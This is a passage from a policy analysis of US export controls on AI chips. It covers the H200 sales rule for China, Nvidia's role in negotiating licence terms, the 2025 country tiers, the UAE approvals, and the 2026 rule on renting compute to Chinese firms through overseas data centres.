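| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| MI300X | AMD | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| MI355X | AMD | More than 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Gaudi 2 | Intel | 6,900 | 2,450 | Yes |
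| Gaudi 3 | Intel | More than 26,000 | 3,700 | No |
| Blackhole p150 | Tenstorrent | 5,000 to 6,500 | 512 | Yes |

AMD's MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP ceiling of 21,000. Officials could have set the ceiling at 16,000 if they wanted to allow only the H200, so they probably chose 21,000 to let AMD's chip in as well. AMD may have asked for this, but officials could just as easily have wanted to treat the two largest American designers alike. Intel's Gaudi 3 does not qualify because it exceeds the TPP ceiling, although its memory is slower than the H200's.

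Some startups can easily meet the ceilings. Tenstorrent's chip is far below both. The bandwidth ceiling also covers only DRAM, the ordinary memory outside the processor. Some newer designs, including d-Matrix's, keep much of their data in faster memory on the processor, which the ceiling doesn't count.

The volume cap is much harder on newcomers. To export 580,000 H200s, Nvidia must have shipped the equivalent of at least 1.16 million to American customers. A startup that has sold 2,000 chips in the United States could export no more than 1,000, and one that has sold only in Europe or the Gulf could export none. The cap also rules out another chip designed only for China, like the H20, because it would have no American sales to count. Officials sensibly wanted to keep most of the supply at home, but the cap ties a company's access to China to its past sales in America, where Nvidia has sold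 more than any other AI chip designer.

BIS also said in its summary of the rule that a chip had to be commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. If officials apply that condition, no chip launched after January 15, 2026, qualifies, however slow it is. The regulatory text doesn't repeat the condition, so a startup with a newer chip might have to ask BIS whether it applies.

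The supply condition, by contrast, favors small designers. One with unsold stock could easily promise that its exports won't delay American orders, which is harder for Nvidia because it has long had more orders than chips. But a startup may struggle to get a large Chinese cloud company to disclose its customers for a small order.

### How Nvidia and its Chinese customers negotiated the licenses

The rule left much of the detail to individual licenses. By late January 2026 the government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy H200s. But Nvidia had not accepted officials' draft of the customer-screening requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which cites Reuters.

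Teter described the negotiations under oath in an interview with two House committees on December 2, 2026. Kessler wanted a single set of license terms and sent him a draft. Teter sent it to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and the cloud company Alibaba, and asked whether they could comply. They proposed edits, which Teter combined into one position and sent to the government. At Kessler's request, he also joined a call with several agencies to explain what the buyers would accept.

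Teter's testimony establishes only that customers proposed edits to the security conditions. House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans wrote in the heading of their summary that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but that is true only if officials adopted some of the edits. According to the committee, the Defense Department has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

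Part of this was ordinary. BIS may negotiate conditions with an applicant, and it makes sense to find out whether buyers can meet a condition before imposing it. Defense, State and Energy also review license applications, so Kessler couldn't adopt Nvidia's version without giving them a chance to object. It was less ordinary to have Nvidia collect the buyers' views and present them to the agencies, because the conditions were meant to guard against those buyers. A security official who wanted stricter screening was hearing about its drawbacks from the company that would lose the sale.

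Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter said he couldn't recall the final threshold, and that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. At $25,000 each, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H200s, so a threshold that high could exempt some very large users from those checks. If officials accepted the proposal, that would be a clear case of a company weakening a security condition, but Teter's answer doesn't establish whether they did.

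Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had also asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee's Republicans called reported front companies. When lawmakers raised reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether diversion within China mattered. Such diversion matters under the January rule because the rule bars sales to military users and to parties on the government's restricted lists.

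Kessler apparently wanted fast approvals too. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said he pressured staff to speed them up. Some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to a summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The objections are hard to interpret because agencies had at times recommended denial just to get more information. Still, the report suggests that review by four departments was a weaker check than it appears on paper.

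There is no sign that a smaller designer had a similar part in the talks. If Kessler's single set of terms became the model for other exporters, AMD or a startup would have to accept conditions that Nvidia and its customers had helped negotiate. Those conditions might suit AMD or the startup well, particularly if Nvidia got stricter ones removed, but neither would have had a chance to ask for different ones.

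### What the government approved and what shipped

More than two months after Trump's announcement, a senior Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, February 24, 2026). By July the government had licensed a broader group of buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

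License files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026, show that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. By TPP, that is as much computing power as 3.9 million H20s. Teter said that Nvidia had shipped relatively few before shipments stopped. The approvals therefore show how many H200s the U.S. government was willing to let Chinese companies buy, which is far more than they received.

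Much of the resistance came from Beijing. Asked in December 2025 whether China would accept the H200, Huang said, "We have no clue." *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said later that month that China was rejecting the chip. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate between Chinese commentators who wanted H200s to speed up AI development and those who wanted to rely on domestic chips to build up China's own supply.

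AMD seems to have done better with its weaker chip. It reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said it was prepared to pay the 15 percent share. It could also apply to sell the MI325X on the same terms as the H200. AMD's sales show that Nvidia wasn't the only beneficiary. But AMD is also an established designer, so its sales don't show that the new policy was open to newcomers in practice.

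### Would the sales keep China dependent on American technology?

Nvidia's main argument for the sales is that they would keep Chinese developers using CUDA, its platform for programming its chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, and moving those programs to another company's hardware takes work. In *Jensen Huang*, a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Huang described the programmability and breadth of this software as Nvidia's real protection from competitors. Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can't buy its chips, they will improve the software for Huawei's, and Huawei can then use the revenue and experience to compete in other countries. Lutnick made much the same case when he defended the H20 reversal in July 2025.

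Critics answer that China is short of chips. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's total computing power, including what its military could use, without taking revenue from Huawei. Critics also doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips, because its government wants to replace them no matter what Washington allows. Chinese companies could use H200s to catch up in AI, then switch to Huawei's chips when those are good enough.

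Beijing's behavior gives each side some support. Chinese officials would have little reason to discourage H200 purchases unless they thought American chips would take sales from domestic ones, which is what Nvidia predicts. But by discouraging those purchases, Beijing also keeps Chinese companies from becoming dependent on American chips. Nvidia's strategy can work only if Beijing allows large purchases for years, and so far it hasn't.

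Huang has also argued that the security risk is small. In May 2026, after traveling to Beijing with Trump, he said China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If he is right, selling H200s would do little to help the Chinese military, but it would also be harder to make China dependent on the chips.

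Teter testified that he had seen little evidence that China's military was using Nvidia chips on a large scale. But he did not know of any checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone. He had not started any himself and couldn't recall whether the licenses he helped negotiate required them. Nvidia is introducing software that tracks its chips, and more than 100,000 are enrolled, but Teter said the software was not well suited to the H200's generation.

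## Did the 2025 country tiers favor large American cloud companies?

The tiers would have given large American cloud companies an edge over smaller ones, but they would also have limited how much the large ones could build abroad. Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the tiers, and BIS dropped them before anyone had to comply. The later approvals in the Gulf favored large companies more clearly, because BIS picked the companies by name.

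### Three groups of countries

Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses to ship AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a week before President Biden left office, extended that requirement to the whole world but exempted some buyers. BIS argued in the rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that advanced AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but could bring large benefits in the hands of approved companies with good security. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

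BIS sorted countries into three groups:

- **Allies.** Buyers in 18 countries, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced no caps.
- **The middle group.** About 143 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced a cap on chips.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** China, Russia and about 20 others remained largely cut off.

The cap for a middle-group country was about 50,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips, according to Tom's Hardware. All buyers there without a special status shared it. Small orders didn't count toward the cap. A buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a license. The White House expected this exception to cover most universities and medical and research institutions, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*.

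Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two kinds of validated end-user status for data centers. Universal status was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized it as a single approval to build data centers anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. National status let companies from places such as the UAE buy up to about 320,000 H100s, which didn't count toward their country's cap.

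### Where an American cloud company could put its chips

Universal status limited where a company could locate its controlled computing power, which BIS measured in TPP. An American company had to keep at least 50 percent of that power in the United States. It could put at most 25 percent in the middle group as a whole, and at most 7 percent in any one country in that group.

A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s would therefore have to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including no more than 70,000 in the UAE. If it used its full allowance in the middle group and kept only the minimum at home, it would have 250,000 left for all 18 allies.

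Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, objected that a company could reach the 25 percent limit in about three and a half countries by putting the maximum of 7 percent in each. He concluded in *America Last?* (2025) that the rule left most of the world with nothing. That is true only if every company puts the maximum in each country it enters. A company could instead put 1 percent in each of 25 countries.

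Glueck had a better point about how the limits grew. If a company added 100,000 H100s in the United States, for any purpose, it could put 7,000 more in each middle-group country, although the risk in those countries hadn't changed. This favored companies that were already building large data centers in America, such as Microsoft. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, more than half of it in the United States, so the 50 percent limit would have constrained it little.

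### What smaller and foreign companies could do

The table shows roughly how many H100s different companies could have installed in the UAE under the rule.

| Company | Route | Limit in the UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American cloud company with 1 million H100s | Universal status | 70,000 |
| American cloud company with 20,000 H100s | Universal status | 1,400 |
| Emirati company such as G42 | National status | About 320,000 |
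| Any company without either status | License | A share of the country's 50,000 |
| Startup | Small orders | 1,700 a year |

Universal status was almost no use to a small American cloud company in any one middle-group country. The status let a company place up to 7 percent of its computing power there, which was less than it could buy in a year through small orders unless it had more than about 24,000 H100s worldwide.

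The security terms were also a greater burden for small companies. Oracle's main complaint about universal status, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), was that it required FedRAMP High, the U.S. government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. The standard requires yearly outside audits and controls on staffing and access. Oracle had been through the process and called it "not for the faint of heart". A company relying on universal status would have had to meet the standard even in allied countries.

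Glueck added that no foreign data center could comply, because one part of the standard requires a site under U.S. jurisdiction. BIS almost certainly didn't intend this, since universal status existed to let companies build abroad. But someone would have had to clarify the requirement with the agency, which is easier for a company with lawyers and lobbyists in Washington.

Still, the tiers didn't exclude small companies. They could have built in allied countries without a cap. At $25,000 each, 1,700 H100s cost more than $42 million, which few startups would have spent in one country in a year. A startup that needed more could have rented from a cloud company with universal status, though that would have sent more business to the large cloud companies.

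A Gulf company without national status would have been in what the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called a race with other importers for its country's cap. To get that status, it had to accept security terms and promise not to use the chips for human rights violations such as mass surveillance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to put as many in the UAE as G42 could with national status. The rule gave an approved Gulf company more room to build in its own country, while American companies could build in many countries under one approval, so it didn't simply protect American cloud companies from Gulf rivals.

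### Where the companies disagreed

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before BIS issued it, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2025), though the three companies wanted different things. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents toolmakers, complained in a letter to President Biden, Virtualization Review (2025) reported.

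Nvidia opposed the rule outright. In a company statement, its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, praised the first Trump administration for letting American industry compete and wrote that Biden's rules "would do nothing to enhance US security" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had no reason to support any part of the caps, because they could reduce its sales no matter which cloud company bought the chips.

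Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal that companies could comment on. Glueck accepted controls on data centers large enough to train the most advanced models, which he said draw too much power to hide. He thought ordinary cloud services posed little risk because the cloud company owns the chips and knows where they are. That is a fair answer to worries about smuggling, but not to worries about Chinese companies renting the chips from abroad. Oracle also has a smaller cloud business than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so its 7 percent would have been fewer chips than theirs.

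In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* urged officials to drop the rule's caps and middle group but keep its security standards and limits on use. Microsoft also wanted Commerce to have more resources, partly to approve companies faster. Of the three positions, this one would have helped large cloud companies most against small ones. With the caps gone, the main barrier left would have been the cost of compliance, which Microsoft could spread over far more chips. But Microsoft also had a sound security argument, since the standards would make it harder to divert chips to China.

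Google and Amazon said less in public. Glueck expected both to apply for universal status, along with Microsoft and Oracle.

Glueck also wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting the largest American cloud companies from global competition. He replied that Oracle didn't need the help. Because he was describing his opponents' argument, his account is weak evidence of what officials intended. If it is accurate, though, officials were trying to help established companies that had asked them not to.

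### Did the final rule move toward any of them?

Oracle's posts describe leaked drafts, which makes a comparison possible. The earliest post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), is dated December 19, 2024.

| Term | Drafts, as Glueck described them | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allies without caps | 20 | 18, without Poland and Switzerland |
| Small orders | Subject to country caps | Outside the country caps |
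| Time before companies had to comply | 60 days | 120 days |

BIS kept the country caps, the location limits and the security terms. The extra time helped every company by giving it until May 15, 2025, to comment before it had to comply. BIS delayed some of the security terms until January 2026. The change to small orders mainly helped small buyers and the chip designers that sold to them. Dropping Poland went against the interests of Microsoft, which announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers there the next month.

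None of these changes clearly favored large cloud companies, and no public evidence ties any of them to a particular company's request. Glueck complained that BIS had not consulted industry at all. That can be true even though the companies lobbied, because companies can lobby BIS without being consulted.

### Why BIS dropped the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

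The decision was closer to what Nvidia and Oracle wanted than to what Microsoft wanted, because BIS dropped the security terms along with the caps. But foreign governments had also applied pressure. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for years for easier access to American technology, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Trump was in Abu Dhabi on May 15, the day companies would have had to start complying with the rule.

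During Trump's trip, the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi*). Its centerpiece, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. The rule would have made the cluster very difficult to build. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, plans to use up to 84 megawatts to power about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1 gigawatt would power about 320,000 chips. If they are all GB300s, the Nvidia chips planned for the cluster, their combined TPP would equal that of about 1.2 million H100s. That is nearly four times what G42 could have bought even with national status, so American companies would have had to supply most of the chips under their own 7 percent limits.

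The administration therefore had a reason independent of any American company's lobbying to drop the rule, though Nvidia also stood to gain from the campus. In January, Fortune had suggested that Trump might like to use export licenses to bargain with middle-group countries.

For most of the middle group, the decision removed the caps. Anyone, including a startup, could sell AI chips to ordinary buyers in Poland or Switzerland without a license. But BIS still enforced its older license requirement in the Gulf. Buyers there no longer had a published path to approval through national status, so they had to rely on individual decisions.

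### The approvals for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, Trump hosted Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum in Washington, along with Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to each of G42 and Humain.

Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each GB300 processor, a TPP of about 60,000. By that measure, 35,000 of them equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the abandoned cap for a country. At 16 bits, they equal closer to 90,000 H100s. Even the higher figure is less than half of what either company could have bought with national status. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the approval covered about 6 percent of them.

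Company access may have helped. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Huang was the public face of Nvidia's pitch to governments and had his own relationships with Gulf leaders. But Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the deals rested on existing agreements between governments. The UAE committed to matching investments in American AI data centers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). No chip company could offer that, so Soliman's explanation fits the terms better.

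American companies may also use some of the Gulf chips. In October 2026, Humain announced its plan for 27,000 Nvidia chips, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. In 2025, Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain.

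### The companies BIS named in July 2026

Saudi Arabia still lacks the special status that the UAE received in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that BIS has to approve recipients by name.

The list appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

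| Recipient | Terms for AI chips in the UAE |
| --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies | No license, but state-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license and no expiry date, including for subsidiaries |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Still needs licenses, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
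| Everyone else | Needs a license or must apply to join the list |

G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by April 2027 or apply again. The rule sets no cap on how many chips the listed companies can receive, but BIS can still block sales for forbidden uses or to forbidden users.

All eight American companies are among the largest in technology or lead in AI development, and BIS didn't explain how it chose them. CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specializes in AI chips, is not on the list, and neither is Anthropic. Their absence doesn't prove that BIS turned them down, because a company with no plans for a data center in the UAE has little reason to seek approval. But a smaller cloud company that wants to build there now has to get approval that Microsoft and Oracle already have.

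The new system is also close to what Microsoft asked for in February 2025, because approved companies face no caps, but it lacks the published security standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. Oracle had complained that BIS wrote the 2025 rule without consulting industry. BIS put Oracle on the list through a final rule that it issued without a public comment period.

Because the list covers buyers rather than chip designers, AMD or a startup can sell to G42 on the same terms as Nvidia. This makes the July rule more open to new chip designers than the November 2025 approvals for GB300s.

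The promise to MGX raises a concern about favoritism toward a politically connected investor, which is different from a tilt toward established firms. MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the Trump family, for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule corrupt and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced Commerce.

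### Which system was harder on newcomers?

The 2025 rule would have favored large companies mainly through its design. A company with more chips at home could put more abroad, and one with more revenue could more easily pay for audits. But the terms were public, and any American company that met them could apply. The largest cloud companies also faced limits, and no cloud company is on record asking for the tiers. The rule therefore resembles Peltzman's examples, where compliance costs help large firms that didn't ask for the regulation.

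Dropping the rule helped newcomers in most of the middle group, because it removed the caps and paperwork for everyone. In the UAE, companies still depended on individual approval, and the large ones were approved first. The UAE government's role in the war with Iran and its investments in America probably explain why the country got special treatment, but they don't explain why BIS listed those eight American companies and no smaller ones.

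Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can each block an ordinary validated end-user approval, have no named role, so an applicant may have fewer officials to persuade. But for the part of the program that covers military and other sensitive goods, BIS said it would consider an applicant's compliance record, which a new company doesn't have.

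## Who settled whether Chinese companies could buy or rent chips abroad?

Government officials settled whether Chinese companies could buy or rent chips abroad, and they ruled mostly against the companies that had profited from the uncertainty. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that suppliers need a license to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. In November it issued a rule that also requires licenses for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote that rule. It gives American cloud companies a direct advantage over foreign ones in five countries, though no public record appears to show that they asked for it.

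A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips might still use them abroad. ByteDance, for example, could have a subsidiary in Singapore buy them. Whether the seller needs a license then depends on whether the requirement covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is Chinese. ByteDance could also rent time on chips that another company owns in Malaysia or Norway and send its work there over the internet. The chips would stay with their owner, so it isn't obvious that anyone exports anything to ByteDance.

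### Why renting didn't count as an export

BIS addressed rentals in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. A company could let people abroad use a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

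This reading fits the EAR, which control goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another. A customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its calculations. The reading probably did little harm in 2009, but it left a serious gap once developers could train leading AI models remotely, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy H100s could still rent thousands of them.

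In its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls. It asked cloud companies how they could comply with further restrictions but didn't impose any. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued three guidance documents, which the research company Kharon saw as focused more narrowly on China's access to chips. In one, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would train models for a Chinese customer's weapons or military intelligence work, but ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

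### Did the parent-company requirement lapse?

The dispute over subsidiaries arose because BIS moved part of the parent-company requirement within its regulations. BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023 for all chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful ".a" chips to another section of the EAR, where it became part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether BIS would still enforce the older parent-company requirement, which was now in the same section.

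Sales to places like Singapore had needed no license before the AI Diffusion Rule, so if the license requirement had lapsed, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its answer on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS reasoned that the license requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) described the guidance as a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023".

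On May 29, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips unrestricted. After BIS issued the guidance, officials spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

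BIS probably has the better legal argument. Because the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement only for the ".a" chips, under the looser reading a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for a mid-range chip but not for one of the fastest in the world. Officials are unlikely to have intended that. BIS also wrote in its January 2026 rule on the H200 that it was keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Keeping it would have made little sense if sales to those companies needed no license, though BIS may have meant subsidiaries in countries where every buyer needed one.

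But the requirement may have been unclear to the companies that had to follow it, even while it remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) treated the requirement as fully in force throughout, while Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance closed an ambiguity created by the rollback. BIS was lenient toward data centers that already had the chips. It told legitimate operators they didn't have to stop using them "until further notice", and pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

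### What companies asked BIS to say

BIS wrote that it had "received questions" about whether it still enforced the requirement, but it didn't say who had asked or what answer they wanted. *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) addresses the rule that introduced the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed it a year before the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement, so it can't show what the industry wanted BIS to say about the later confusion.

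A company that gained from the doubt also had little reason to resolve it. Any exporter could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion, but a strict answer would have ended its sales to Chinese subsidiaries, while a competitor that hadn't asked could have kept selling. The anonymous memo helped make the question urgent within two days.

### Who gained while the questions were open

Chinese developers and young foreign cloud companies that needed a large first customer gained the most from rentals. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s at a data center in Norway. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and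 Microsoft.

Unclear rules don't always favor established firms. The freedom to rent chips to Chinese customers helped a newcomer grow in cloud computing. Among chip designers, it mainly helped Nvidia, an established firm, because those customers wanted Nvidia's chips and Nvidia got paid no matter who owned them.

It is harder to say who gained from the confusion about subsidiaries, because there is no public count of the chips suppliers sold them without licenses. BIS considers unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries in 2025 to have been violations when they happened, so suppliers that made them could still face penalties.

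### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, after a dispute within the cabinet. Both its content and its authorship were unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The rule controls the chips rather than defining renting them as an export. A supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Officials review the applications case by case. In Wiley's reading, BIS has greatly narrowed its 2009 position but hasn't abandoned it.

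An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold of 12 million. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $19 million. It takes fewer of the newer chips, about 333 B200s or 200 GB300s, and 200 GB300s fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. ByteDance's B200s in Norway total more than 72 million TPP, over six times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule had let ordinary buyers in the middle group of countries get more than twice the threshold each year without a license.

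Several other provisions make the threshold harder to avoid, as Morrison Foerster explains:

- **Linked data centers.** An operator must add up the computing power at sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. It can't put 500 H200s for ByteDance in each of two linked buildings and treat them separately.
- **Changes in use.** If a data center starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a license, even if it had no part in the original export.
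- **Foreign-made equipment.** The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. That exemption doesn't apply here, so an operator can't escape the rule by buying the chips inside a foreign-made server.

Because the threshold is a fixed amount, it places an unusually light burden on small operators. A company with 500 H200s can rent all of them to Chinese customers without reaching it. A large cloud company would exceed it by renting them a tiny share of its chips, and may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest of its network.

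The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. BIS said these didn't pose the same security threat. TikTok and online shops rely on them, so the exemption preserves some Chinese business for every cloud company. It is also hard to determine whether a customer's use is exempt, because the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next.

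Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A disputed license application can take that long or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day might still miss the deadline.

### The exclusion for American companies

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the end customer is. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But shipments to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a license if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan describes the reports as monthly.

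The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. An American company in Malaysia still needs its supplier to get a license if it plans to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies. The table shows how the two requirements and the older one on Chinese subsidiaries would apply to hypothetical projects. In these examples, ByteDance wants to train AI models, so the recommender exemption doesn't help.

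| Buyer and project | License needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Malaysian cloud company, 1,000 H200s in Malaysia for local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American cloud company, same project | No, but the exporter must report |
| American cloud company, 1,000 H200s in Malaysia for ByteDance | Yes, because of the customer |
| British cloud company, 1,000 H200s in Norway for European customers | No |
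| British cloud company, 1,000 H200s in Norway for ByteDance | Yes, because of the customer |
| British cloud company, 500 H200s in Norway for ByteDance | No, because it is below the threshold |
| ByteDance subsidiary, any number of H200s in Norway | Yes, because of the parent |

The first two rows show a direct advantage for American companies. Suppose the Malaysian company could rent out its 1,000 H200s for $2.50 an hour each. It would lose $60,000 in revenue each day it waited, or $5.4 million over 90 days, more than a fifth of what the chips cost. It might not have to pay for the chips until they arrived, but its American competitor could sign up the same customers in the meantime. The Malaysian company might also be refused after waiting.

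American companies may have a further advantage at home. The data center control requires a license for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside it, although BIS describes the control as covering sites "wherever located". If so, a Chinese company that loses its data center in Malaysia could look for one in the United States.

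The exclusion is designed to favor American companies over foreign ones, whatever the American company's size. An American startup qualifies on the same terms as Microsoft, without having to get onto a list like the one for the UAE and without a cap tied to its data centers at home. Established companies will still gain most at first because they already have projects, such as Google's $15 billion project in Malaysia.

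The government says it requires licenses in these countries for security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass chips on to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip in Humain's Saudi plan, that would be about 480,000 chips. The estimate doesn't show how many passed through these five countries.

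Treating American buyers as safer makes some sense, because American investigators can subpoena a company in Seattle far more easily than one in Johor, and the Seattle company's executives have more to lose from a prosecution. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of security. The exclusion covers an American startup with poor customer screening but not a careful Japanese company, even though Japan is an ally. Officials could have exempted any company that passed an audit, as they planned to do under the AI Diffusion Rule. A nationality test takes far less staff to run, which may be why they chose it, but it also means foreign companies lose sales regardless of how they handle chips.

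### Nvidia's own limit on Chinese customers

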